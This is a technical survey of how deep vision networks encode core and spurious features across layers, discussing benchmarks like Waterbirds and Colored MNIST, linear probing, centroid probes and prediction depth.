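# Where core and spurious features are encoded across the layers of deep vision networks

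## Core and spurious features, and the parts of a vision network

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each transform the output of the layer before. A training procedure sets the network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, from labelled examples. Training improves the network's answers on those examples but does not check how the network arrives at them. If an object usually appears in one kind of place, the network can get most answers right from the place alone.

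In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of lakes, oceans or forests. The network has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

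The shape of the bird is a core feature, meaning that it defines the class and predicts it wherever people use the model. The water is a spurious feature, which correlates with the class in the training data but not in general. A group consists of all images with the same class and the same value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups in its 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four counts but assign them to the opposite groups, with 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. This contradicts the original description of the dataset, in which the smallest group is waterbirds on land.

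Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, in the standard way on Waterbirds and on the CelebA hair-colour task, with three settings. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
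| Default settings, to convergence | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

The averages barely change because the worst group is so small. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. A network could misclassify 40% of them and still average 99.5% if it made no other mistakes. On any new mixture of the same four groups, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. But worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training time and settings. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% from standard training of the same architecture on their own version of Waterbirds, so a ten-point difference between two papers may mean very little.

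Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the problem into a formula. Write y for the class, c for the core features and a for the spurious feature. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | c, a) = P(c | y) / P(c) × P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) × P(y)

The first ratio measures how strongly the core features indicate the class, and P(y) is how common the class is. The middle ratio measures the effect of the background and equals 1 when background and class are unrelated. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds appear on water backgrounds. As a rough estimate without conditioning on c, a water background therefore multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7. In the test data, each class appears equally often on land and on water, so the correct multiplier is 1, and a network that still applies the multiplier from training makes mistakes.

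The formula does not determine which feature counts as core. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found that very few papers rely on a formal causal definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. The definitions above use the first two criteria. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists "shortcuts", "dataset biases" and "group robustness" as other names for the same problem. It also lists "simplicity bias", the tendency of networks to favor the easier of two predictive patterns, which is one explanation of why they rely on the background.

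### The test datasets

Five datasets recur in the research on where networks encode these features.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Correlation in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water background | 95% in each class |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of a digit | Red or green colour | Colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of images |
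| MNIST-CIFAR Dominoes | Car or truck | Handwritten 0 or 1 | 100%, in later versions also 99% and 95% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 88%, 94% or 99% |

CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities, and the correlation was already in them when they were collected. Gender isn't confined to one region of an image, so researchers can't cut it out the way they can cut out a background. Singla and Feizi (2021) warn in *Salient ImageNet* that their method, which locates spurious features with heatmaps, may not work for such attributes.

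In Colored MNIST, the core feature, digit shape, predicts the training labels less well than the spurious feature, colour. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and those from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time at best. They coloured the digits to agree with the final label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, while a network that saw the digits in grey reached 73.0% on the test set. Some later studies, including *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), don't flip the labels. Shape then predicts the label perfectly, so there is much less advantage in relying on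 colour.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the Dominoes images by stacking a digit on top of a small photograph, with a 0 over a car for one class and a 1 over a truck for the other. Both halves predict the class perfectly, so the training data don't show which one is core, and the experimenters choose the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues weakened the link between digit and class to 99% and 95%, so that in some examples only the vehicle indicates the right class. They also made versions with clothing or other digits in the lower half.

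Liang and Zou (2022) built MetaShift by sorting ordinary photographs by context. In the training data, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. When the share of exceptions fell from 12% to 1%, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 71.5% to 56.2%, and its average accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 84.0% to 75.9%. These numbers are not quite comparable with those for Waterbirds, because the training set has only 1,700 images and the training code draws extra copies from small groups.

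MetaShift results also call for caution because errors on it probably have a lot to do with hard pictures and scarce data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) measured how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compared the probabilities the two networks assigned to the correct labels of the worst group. The logarithm of the ratio was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST and 0.18 for MetaShift. They also found that the ranking of remedies depends on the dataset. Last-layer retraining, which fits a new final layer on balanced data, came first of 22 methods on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another photographic dataset. A result on Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence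 for a general claim about vision networks.

### From image to class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, the convolutional network used in most work on Waterbirds and CelebA. Its input is a photograph represented as three 224 by 224 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 64 small filters over the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of values for how strongly that pattern appears at each position. Four stages of further convolutions follow. The maps become smaller and more numerous from stage to stage, and each value in a later map summarises a larger part of the image.

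| Part of a ResNet-50 | Output |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 maps of 112 × 112 |
| Stage 1 | 256 maps of 56 × 56 |
| Stage 2 | 512 maps of 28 × 28 |
| Stage 3 | 1,024 maps of 14 × 14 |
| Stage 4 | 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 |
| Global average pooling | 2,048 numbers |
| Classification head | One score per class |

Each of these parts outputs a representation of the image. Within a stage, layers are grouped into small blocks, and each block adds a learned correction F(x) to its input x, giving y = F(x) + x. He and colleagues found that these corrections tend to be small, so a block's input usually passes through almost unchanged, and information from an early block can travel far up the network. Where the size or number of the maps changes, x needs an extra transformation before the addition.

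Global average pooling replaces each of the last 2,048 maps with its mean, which discards most of the information about where in the picture a pattern appeared. The resulting 2,048 numbers, r₁, r₂ and so on, form the penultimate representation. From these, the classification head computes the score for class i as the weighted sum wᵢ₁r₁ + wᵢ₂r₂ + … plus a constant. Singla and Feizi rank the numbers by their importance to a class by multiplying each number's average value by its weight for that class. Even a large number that responds to water adds almost nothing to a class's score if its weight is close to zero.

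Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, cut the image into patches and pass them through a stack of similar blocks, without the clear stages of a ResNet. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compares both kinds of network and divides the middle of a small transformer into four equal parts, so the third quarter of the network is only roughly comparable between the two designs.

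Researchers train these networks in two main ways. In supervised training, every image has a class label, and training adjusts all the weights, including the head's, to reduce the average error on the labels. Self-supervised training uses no labels. It gives the network an artificial task, such as producing similar representations for two altered copies of one photograph, and researchers then fit a classification head for the task they care about. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that "spurious" is harder to define here, because there is no label yet to separate the bird from the background. They call a feature spurious if it occurs with the core feature in most training images but is of no use for the later task. The initial weights matter in both kinds of training. Many Waterbirds studies start with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so their networks have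 already learned a good deal about objects before they are trained on Waterbirds.

The phrase "final layers" can mean three different parts of a network. Kirichenko and colleagues use "last layer" to mean the classification head. Other authors mean the last convolutional stage, stage 4 in the table. In self-supervised work, the phrase can also mean the projection head, a small network that sits on top of the encoder (everything up to the pooled representation) during training and that researchers normally discard afterwards.

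These differences matter for whether the final layers bring back a reliance on spurious cues that earlier layers would have let a classifier avoid. If the fault lies in the classification head, it is easy to repair by refitting the head on better data. For two classes, the head of a ResNet-50 has only 4,098 parameters. If the last convolutional stage has already discarded the shape of the bird, a new head cannot recover it, and a classifier would have to read an earlier representation. A fault in the projection head might disappear when researchers remove that head, unless training through it has already shaped the encoder underneath.

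### Decodable, used and harmful

Studies of depth often conflate three questions that need separate experiments. One is whether a feature is decodable at a given layer, meaning that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on that layer's frozen output) can detect it. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

Testing whether a prediction depends on a feature requires changing the feature in the image and checking whether the prediction changes. Shah and colleagues did this with Dominoes by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell to 50% when the digit was random but held steady when the vehicle was random, so the network relied on the digit alone. Kirichenko and colleagues later trained networks on Dominoes images in which the digit always matched the class. The networks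 scored 0% on the worst group. Yet where the lower half held clothing or another digit, a new linear classifier on the final features could still identify this core feature with high accuracy, even though the networks did not use it for their predictions.

Waterbirds gives a less extreme case. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on images with plain grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, at least with the help of its ImageNet weights, but it relied on the background instead when there was one. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on what else is in the picture.

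The harm a layer does is the accuracy the model loses because of what that layer learned. Tsoy and Konstantinov object that earlier probing studies describe representations without tracing this loss to specific layers. They compare two networks, one trained on skewed data, where the spurious feature predicts the class, and one trained on clean data, where it does not. The total harm is the gap between the two networks' error rates on clean test images. They then train some parts of a network on skewed data and the others on clean data to estimate how much of that gap each part accounts for.

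The answers can differ for the same layer. A background may be easy to decode from stage 4 but do no harm there because the classification head gives it no weight. A network may depend heavily on the background without losing accuracy, as long as the test images have the same correlation as the training images. A layer can also reduce accuracy without adding any information about the background, if it discards the shape of the bird and leaves later layers with little but the background to use.

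## What linear probes find at each layer

A linear probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover a feature from the output of a single layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers at many points in a network, because they take a reading at each layer without changing the network itself. Probing a layer takes four steps:

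1. Freeze the trained network so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run a set of images through it and store the layer's output for each one, together with a label for the feature of interest, such as the colour of the object.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the stored output.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new images in which the core and spurious features are independent of each other.

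If hₖ is the output of layer k for one image, the probe computes

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(W hₖ + b)

W contains a row of weights for each label, and b contains a constant for each. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting W and b is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio probed for the classes that the network had learned to predict, but the same method works for a background or a colour. Some researchers use class probes as replacement classifiers. Others find the depth at which a prediction stops changing by using nearest-neighbour probes, which compare an image with similar training images.

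The fourth step matters because a probe can succeed by detecting the wrong feature. Suppose a layer encodes the type of bird but nothing about the background. A background probe fitted and tested on the Waterbirds training images would score 95% by predicting "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird. On images that show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, it would score 50%. The images used for fitting should be balanced too. Otherwise the probe may rely on the bird even when the layer does encode the background, and its accuracy on balanced images will then understate how much background information the layer encodes.

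This separation is hard to achieve in ordinary photographs. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) fitted colour probes at every block of five pretrained vision networks and tested them only on kinds of object absent from the fitting data. The probes could still recover an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, from greyscale pictures. They were more accurate when the colour was visible, but a colour probe on natural images evidently measures some mixture of colour and object recognition.

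An invented example shows how to interpret the results of a well-designed test. A network is trained to classify seven shapes, each of which appears equally often in each of seven colours. A researcher probes the network for shape and colour at three depths, then repeats the probing on a copy with random weights. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent.

| Layer | Shape, untrained | Shape, trained | Colour, untrained | Colour, trained |
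|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 35 | 40 | 99 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 40 | 80 | 98 | 90 |
| Stage 4 | 38 | 98 | 97 | 55 |

At stage 1, colour is much easier to decode than shape, but training did not cause this difference. At stage 4, training has raised decoding accuracy by 60 points for shape and lowered it by 42 points for colour. Colour can still be decoded there more accurately than the 14% expected from guessing, so it is "present" compared with guessing but "suppressed" compared with the untrained network.

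### What to compare a probe with

The lowest baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance, which is one in seven when there are seven equally common labels. When the labels are uneven, the baseline is the share of the most common label. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training images, so a bird-type probe that always predicted "landbird" would score 77% on them.

An untrained network is a more demanding baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network on handwritten digits before any training. The probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of random weights. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. A random layer produces many combinations of the pixels, and some happen to be useful to a linear classifier. A probe accuracy of 98% on this task is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

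Layers also differ in size, and a fair comparison between them needs the same number of probe inputs at each depth. Stage 1 of a ResNet-50 outputs about 800,000 numbers per image and stage 4 about 100,000. A probe with that many inputs has so many weights to fit that it can overfit, and Alain and Bengio warn that its accuracy can then become meaningless. They suggest using a fixed random subset of the numbers or replacing each feature map with its average. Averaging leaves 256 numbers at stage 1 and 2,048 at stage 4, so the later probe then has eight times as many inputs as the earlier one. It also discards the positions of the edges in an image, which probably hurts a shape probe more than a colour probe.

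For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found that probes on the averaged feature maps misclassified 88% of images at the end of stage 1, 76% at the end of stage 2, 51% at the end of stage 3 and 31% at the end of stage 4. The growing number of maps can't explain all of the drop in error, because the number stays at 1,024 within stage 3 and the error still fell from 77% to 51% there.

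This improvement may seem odd, because a layer cannot add information about the image. If X is the original input, Y the output of one layer and Z the output of the next, then the data processing inequality gives

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The later layers make the class easier for a linear classifier to extract, even though they contain no more information about it. The same inequality limits what the final layers can do with a spurious feature. If the earlier layers had removed every trace of the background, stage 4 could not restore it. Stage 4 can make a faint trace easier to decode, and the classification head can give it more weight.

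A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in a review of probing methods. The feature may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use. A more flexible probe would find more, but it might also learn more of the task itself instead of relying on what the network encodes. To check for this in language models, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn the labels, which it can do only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

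### Shape, texture and colour in synthetic images

Work on competing visual features starts from an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in *What shapes feature representations?*. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images, with 100 versions of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and position and rotation varied at random. They trained networks to classify one of the three features and held out some values of the others, so a network trained to classify colour had to do so on unfamiliar shapes. All their probes used data in which the features were independent.

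The experiments probed a ResNet-50 just before and after global average pooling. They also probed AlexNet, an older convolutional network, at the end of its convolutional layers and in the two fully connected layers that follow. The experiments therefore cover only the upper part of each network.

Linear probes could decode colour, shape and texture well above chance even in untrained networks. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy at the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen also tested images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, where the large letter counts as shape and the small one as texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. Accuracy for an untrained ResNet-50 was about 25% before pooling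 and slightly lower after it.

Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless accuracy was already perfect. It made the other features harder to decode, though accuracy for them stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these other features were most decodable at the last convolutional layer and became less decodable with each fully connected layer. Taken alone, this would suggest that the last layers before the output filter out what the task doesn't need.

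But the same decline appeared in the untrained AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units each for the Trifeature tasks, while the last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers. Reducing the image to 29 numbers loses information even without training. Comparing the trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids this problem and supports the claim that training suppresses irrelevant features. The decline from one layer to the next is much weaker evidence for that claim.

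In a second set of experiments, two features predicted the label perfectly, as both halves of the image do in Dominoes. The networks never represented the two equally well. When the features were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. Shape was even harder to decode from the last convolutional layer than it had been before training. When the features were shape and texture, the same happened to texture. The order of decodability (colour, then shape, then texture) was the same in ResNet-50 and in the untrained networks. If colour is the spurious feature and shape the core one, training on perfectly skewed data can damage the representation of the core feature as well as leaving it unused.

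The results differ when only one feature is perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature matched the first, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. Training usually left the second feature as easy to decode as in the untrained network or made it harder. The strength of the correlation made little difference, except that at 90% the second feature became slightly easier to decode. A network can therefore train on data with a fairly strong spurious correlation without the spurious feature becoming easier to decode. The correlation in Waterbirds is 95%, which is above the range they tested.

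One experiment tested whether a small network without convolutions would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The hard feature depended on whether exactly one of two digits was a 1, which no linear classifier can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy feature, even though it made more mistakes that way. Linear probes could then no longer recover the hard feature reliably, and nonlinear probes did little better.

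Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson later obtained a more encouraging result with Dominoes, where the unused half of the image often remained decodable with high accuracy. The tasks probably gave different results partly because even random layers preserve some information about the outline of a shoe or a digit, whereas the hard feature in the strings could be decoded only at chance before training. A network that finds an easier solution early may never learn to compute such a feature. Bird images are presumably closer to Dominoes, particularly when the network starts with ImageNet weights.

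In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it (its availability), which the Trifeature experiments had not separated. They found that networks can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one. In their theoretical analysis, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has this bias and a purely linear model does not. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) included vision experiments similar to Trifeature and found that networks represent simpler features and features learned earlier more strongly, even when they have learned all the features equally well. So a network that represents colour more strongly than shape in a given layer doesn't necessarily rely on colour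 more.

### Shape and texture from the first convolution to the last

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) covered the layers that Hermann and Lampinen left out. It studied networks trained on ImageNet, where texture is often a useful guide to the class. Texture becomes a spurious feature when objects have unfamiliar surfaces, for example in drawings.

Their first method estimates what share of a layer's output encodes each feature. They redrew photographs in five different textures and formed two kinds of pairs. A shape pair consists of one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair consists of two different photographs in the same texture. If a unit responds similarly to both images of a shape pair, across many pairs, it encodes something about shape. With ρ as the correlation between the unit's two responses, the mutual information between them is at least

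−½ log(1 − ρ²)

provided that the responses follow a normal distribution. Islam and colleagues added up the correlations for shape and for texture over all units in a layer and converted the totals into shares. They assigned what was left to a third category for everything else.

The second method measures how much of an object's outline a simple classifier can recover. It freezes the network and trains a single convolutional layer on the output of each stage. One version of this classifier separates objects from background, and another also predicts the class of every pixel. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories and multiplied by 100.

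The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. Islam and colleagues call the first convolution stage 1, so the stage numbers here are one lower than theirs. The third column of shares comes from a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with randomly altered textures that force a network to rely more on shape.

| Layer | Shape share (%) | Texture share (%) | Shape share, stylized training (%) | Outline score | Outline and class score |
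|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.5 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 1 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 2 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 3 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 17.7 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 4 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that every stage encodes shape and that the last two encode the most. Their evidence for the early stages is weaker than it looks. They also tested a BagNet, a modified ResNet whose features each use only a small patch of the image, in this case 9 by 9 pixels. It can't detect the outline of a whole object, yet its shape share at the last stage was 13.5%, about the same as the 12% to 15% found in the early stages of a normal ResNet. The outline scores have a similar problem, because the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 scored 48.0, higher than the first convolution of the trained one.

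The evidence for the later stages is stronger. Stages 3 and 4 have almost the same outline score, but the score for outline and class rises from 33.9 at stage 3 to 50.9 at stage 4, so stage 4 seems to add information about what the object is rather than where its edges are. Changing the training data also affected shape and texture encoding almost entirely in these two stages. Stylized training raised the shape share at stage 4 from 17.0% to 26.2% and cut the texture share from 33.8% to 23.3%, while the first convolution and stages 1 and 2 hardly changed.

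Earlier stages may contain information that stage 4 has lost. When Islam and colleagues combined stages 1 to 4, the outline score rose to 77.3, from 70.6 for stage 4 alone. But this gain may partly reflect the combined classifier's larger number of inputs and the finer feature maps at stage 1, which have eight times the resolution of stage 4 in each direction and make it easier to draw an accurate edge. The score for outline and class rose by less than three points, so there is little sign that the early stages hold much extra information about which object is in the picture.

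Texture doesn't necessarily become harder to decode as its share of a layer's variation falls. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) used linear probes to decode texture categories from an early, a middle and a deep layer of several convolutional networks and transformers. Accuracy was highest in the deep layer for every model except iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next piece of an image, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layer. A probe needs only a few directions that separate the categories, even if those directions account for little of the layer's variation. However, the probes worked poorly on altered versions of the textures, so even an accurate probe may depend on details of the images used to fit it.

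### Brain scans with known biases

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (Stanley and colleagues, *EBioMedicine*, 2024) came closer to a practical case than the work of Hermann and Lampinen, who used simple figures, or Islam and colleagues, who did not test a spurious correlation with the class. Stanley and colleagues used synthetic magnetic resonance images of the brain, in which they knew exactly which changes came from a disease and which from a bias. One kind of bias altered the shape of the brain and another the brightness of the image. They trained a convolutional network to detect the disease and measured how strongly each layer represented the disease and the biases.

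This kind of control is impossible in real scans. Stanley and colleagues note in an earlier paper, *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, that networks trained on medical images can encode the scanner type or the patient's demographic group. These findings suggest that a network may use this information in its diagnosis, but researchers don't know how the patients' scans would have looked without the bias.

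With the synthetic scans, Stanley and colleagues found the biases at every depth of the network. Stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that the network used the bias as a shortcut. When several biases were present, those affecting brightness influenced shortcut learning more than those affecting shape. This fits the Trifeature results, where networks favoured colour over shape, and brightness is probably easier for a convolutional network to extract than a change in anatomy. The scan results come from one type of network and one type of image, but they are direct evidence against attributing shortcut learning to the layer where a probe best detects the bias.

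### Decodable but unused

The geometry of the classification head explains why a feature can be easy to decode and still have no effect. In a two-class ResNet-50, the prediction depends only on which score is larger. If r is the penultimate representation, the difference between the scores is

(w₁ − w₂) · r + (b₁ − b₂)

The head's prediction changes only when the representation r moves along w₁ − w₂, the difference between the two class weight vectors. A linear probe for the background can use all 2,048 dimensions of r, so it could reach 100% accuracy using only the 2,047 directions at right angles to w₁ − w₂, which don't affect the prediction.

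In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can treat two sets of images identically even when they are linearly separable in an intermediate layer. A later layer may have zero weights for the direction that separates them, or a ReLU may map both sets to zero. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion from experiments on language models. It argues that networks can encode a property incidentally, so probes cannot determine whether a task needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence.

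*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to separate objects from their background in natural images, then tested them on artificial images with only one cue, such as symmetry or the outward curve of an edge. The probes did poorly with several of these cues. New probes trained directly on the artificial images did much better, so the transformers had encoded the cues, but these were only weakly linked to whatever distinguished objects from background in natural images.

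Walker and colleagues tested the problem with FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They gave each image one of ten colours and varied how closely colour correlated with clothing type, from random assignment to a perfect match. At each of six levels of correlation, they trained five networks, each with three convolutional layers followed by a two-layer classifier. A linear probe on the classifier's input could decode colour at every level, even when colour was random and therefore useless for the task. It was therefore impossible to tell from the probe results alone which networks had a reason to use colour.

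They propose fitting the probe to a different quantity, which they call a centroid. It describes how the rest of the network responds to small changes in a layer's output. Let J(h) be the Jacobian, a table of how much each final score changes when each number in h changes slightly. The centroid is the sum of its rows:

μ(h) = J(h)ᵀ 1

where 1 is a column of ones. For a classifier with one hidden ReLU layer, f(h) = V ReLU(Uh + c) + d, this becomes

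μ(h) = Uᵀ D(h) Vᵀ 1

Here U and V are the weights of the two layers, c and d are constants, and D(h) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Only D(h) varies between images, so colour is decodable from the centroid only if it affects which hidden units are active. In the FashionMNIST experiment, centroid probes decoded colour to the extent that it was relevant to the task, while ordinary probes decoded it regardless of relevance.

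Walker and colleagues' use of "spurious" can mislead. They call a feature spurious if a network represents it without using it, so random colour is spurious in their sense. The centroid method is supposed to detect colour that the network has learned to use, which is spurious in the usual sense.

The method is a promising but narrow remedy for the weakness of probes. The colour experiment covers one layer of a small network. Under the formula, the method also wouldn't work on the classification head of a ResNet-50, which is the most obvious place to apply it in that network. The head is linear and has no hidden units, so its centroid is the same for every image and no probe could decode anything from it. A researcher would have to start from an earlier layer and include at least one ReLU in the part of the network under study.

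Adding up the rows of the Jacobian can also hide an effect. If colour raises the score for "shirt" and lowers the score for "coat" by the same amount, the changes cancel, even though together they may decide the prediction. Conversely, the sum can make colour appear to affect the prediction when it does not, since colour may switch some hidden units on or off without changing which class gets the highest score.

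## How early in the network a prediction settles

Prediction depth, unlike a linear probe, starts from the network's own answer and finds the layer from which that answer stays the same. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed it as a measure of how hard an image is for a given network. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and store their representations at a series of layers, including the input and the final class probabilities.
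2. Run the image of interest through the same network. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar representations.
3. Take the most common label among those 30 as the layer's answer.
4. Find the earliest layer from which every answer, up to the output, matches the network's final prediction.

If cᵢ(x) is the answer at layer i for image x and ŷ(x) is the network's prediction, then

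depth(x) = min { l : cᵢ(x) = ŷ(x) for every i ≥ l }

The true label of x doesn't appear in the formula, so wrong predictions have a depth too.

Baldock and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of linear probes because a linear probe could separate all the training images by class after the first convolution in VGG16, an older convolutional network. With probes, every training image would have seemed to settle almost at once. Nearest-neighbour accuracy stays lower until images of the same class form clusters.

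Here is an invented example. A network trained on Waterbirds sees a landbird on water and wrongly predicts "waterbird".

| Layer | Neighbours labelled waterbird | Neighbours labelled landbird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 14 | 16 | Landbird |
| 1 | 22 | 8 | Waterbird |
| 2 | 19 | 11 | Waterbird |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | Landbird |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | Waterbird |
| 5 (output) | 27 | 3 | Waterbird |

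The prediction depth is 4. Layer 1 already gave the final answer, but layer 3 gave a different one, so the prediction had not settled. If four of the neighbours at layer 3 had carried the other label, the depth would have been 1. A single image's depth can therefore depend on a few neighbours, so averages over many images are more reliable.

Searching the training set at every layer is slow, so *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compresses the representations and searches for approximate neighbours. It still measures difficulty by prediction depth.

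### Early answers are usually right

Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of each network on each of four datasets of small images, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. When the prediction for a held-out image settled in an early layer, it was more often correct, and different copies agreed on it more often. The networks also tended to learn these images earlier in training. An early prediction alone is therefore not evidence of a spurious feature, since most of these easy images are typical members of their class.

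For some held-out images, the prediction settled early on the wrong class. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, these images included birds flying against a blue sky, which the networks classified as airplanes. A network that relied on the sky would make this mistake, though the bird's outline may also have contributed.

Later layers undid a correct answer for other images. For 100 such images, the neighbours at layer 4 of a ResNet-18 gave the correct class 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. This doesn't show that a spurious feature was responsible. Baldock and colleagues also picked the images partly by the depth at which their predictions settled when the images were in the training set with their true labels, information that isn't available for a new image.

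The layer at which a prediction settles depends on the training method as well as the image. When Baldock and colleagues changed the loss function and the optimiser so that training no longer encouraged confident predictions, the classes formed clusters only in the last layers. Comparing depths between two datasets therefore requires networks trained in the same way.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias can make a network underuse the more complex of two predictive features even when both are equally reliable. Shah and colleagues found an extreme case in artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all of which predicted the class. The network's performance fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled but did not change when all 249 complex features were scrambled.

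A feature's simplicity is harder to define. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies relied on partly synthetic images because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their definition covers only networks with one hidden layer.

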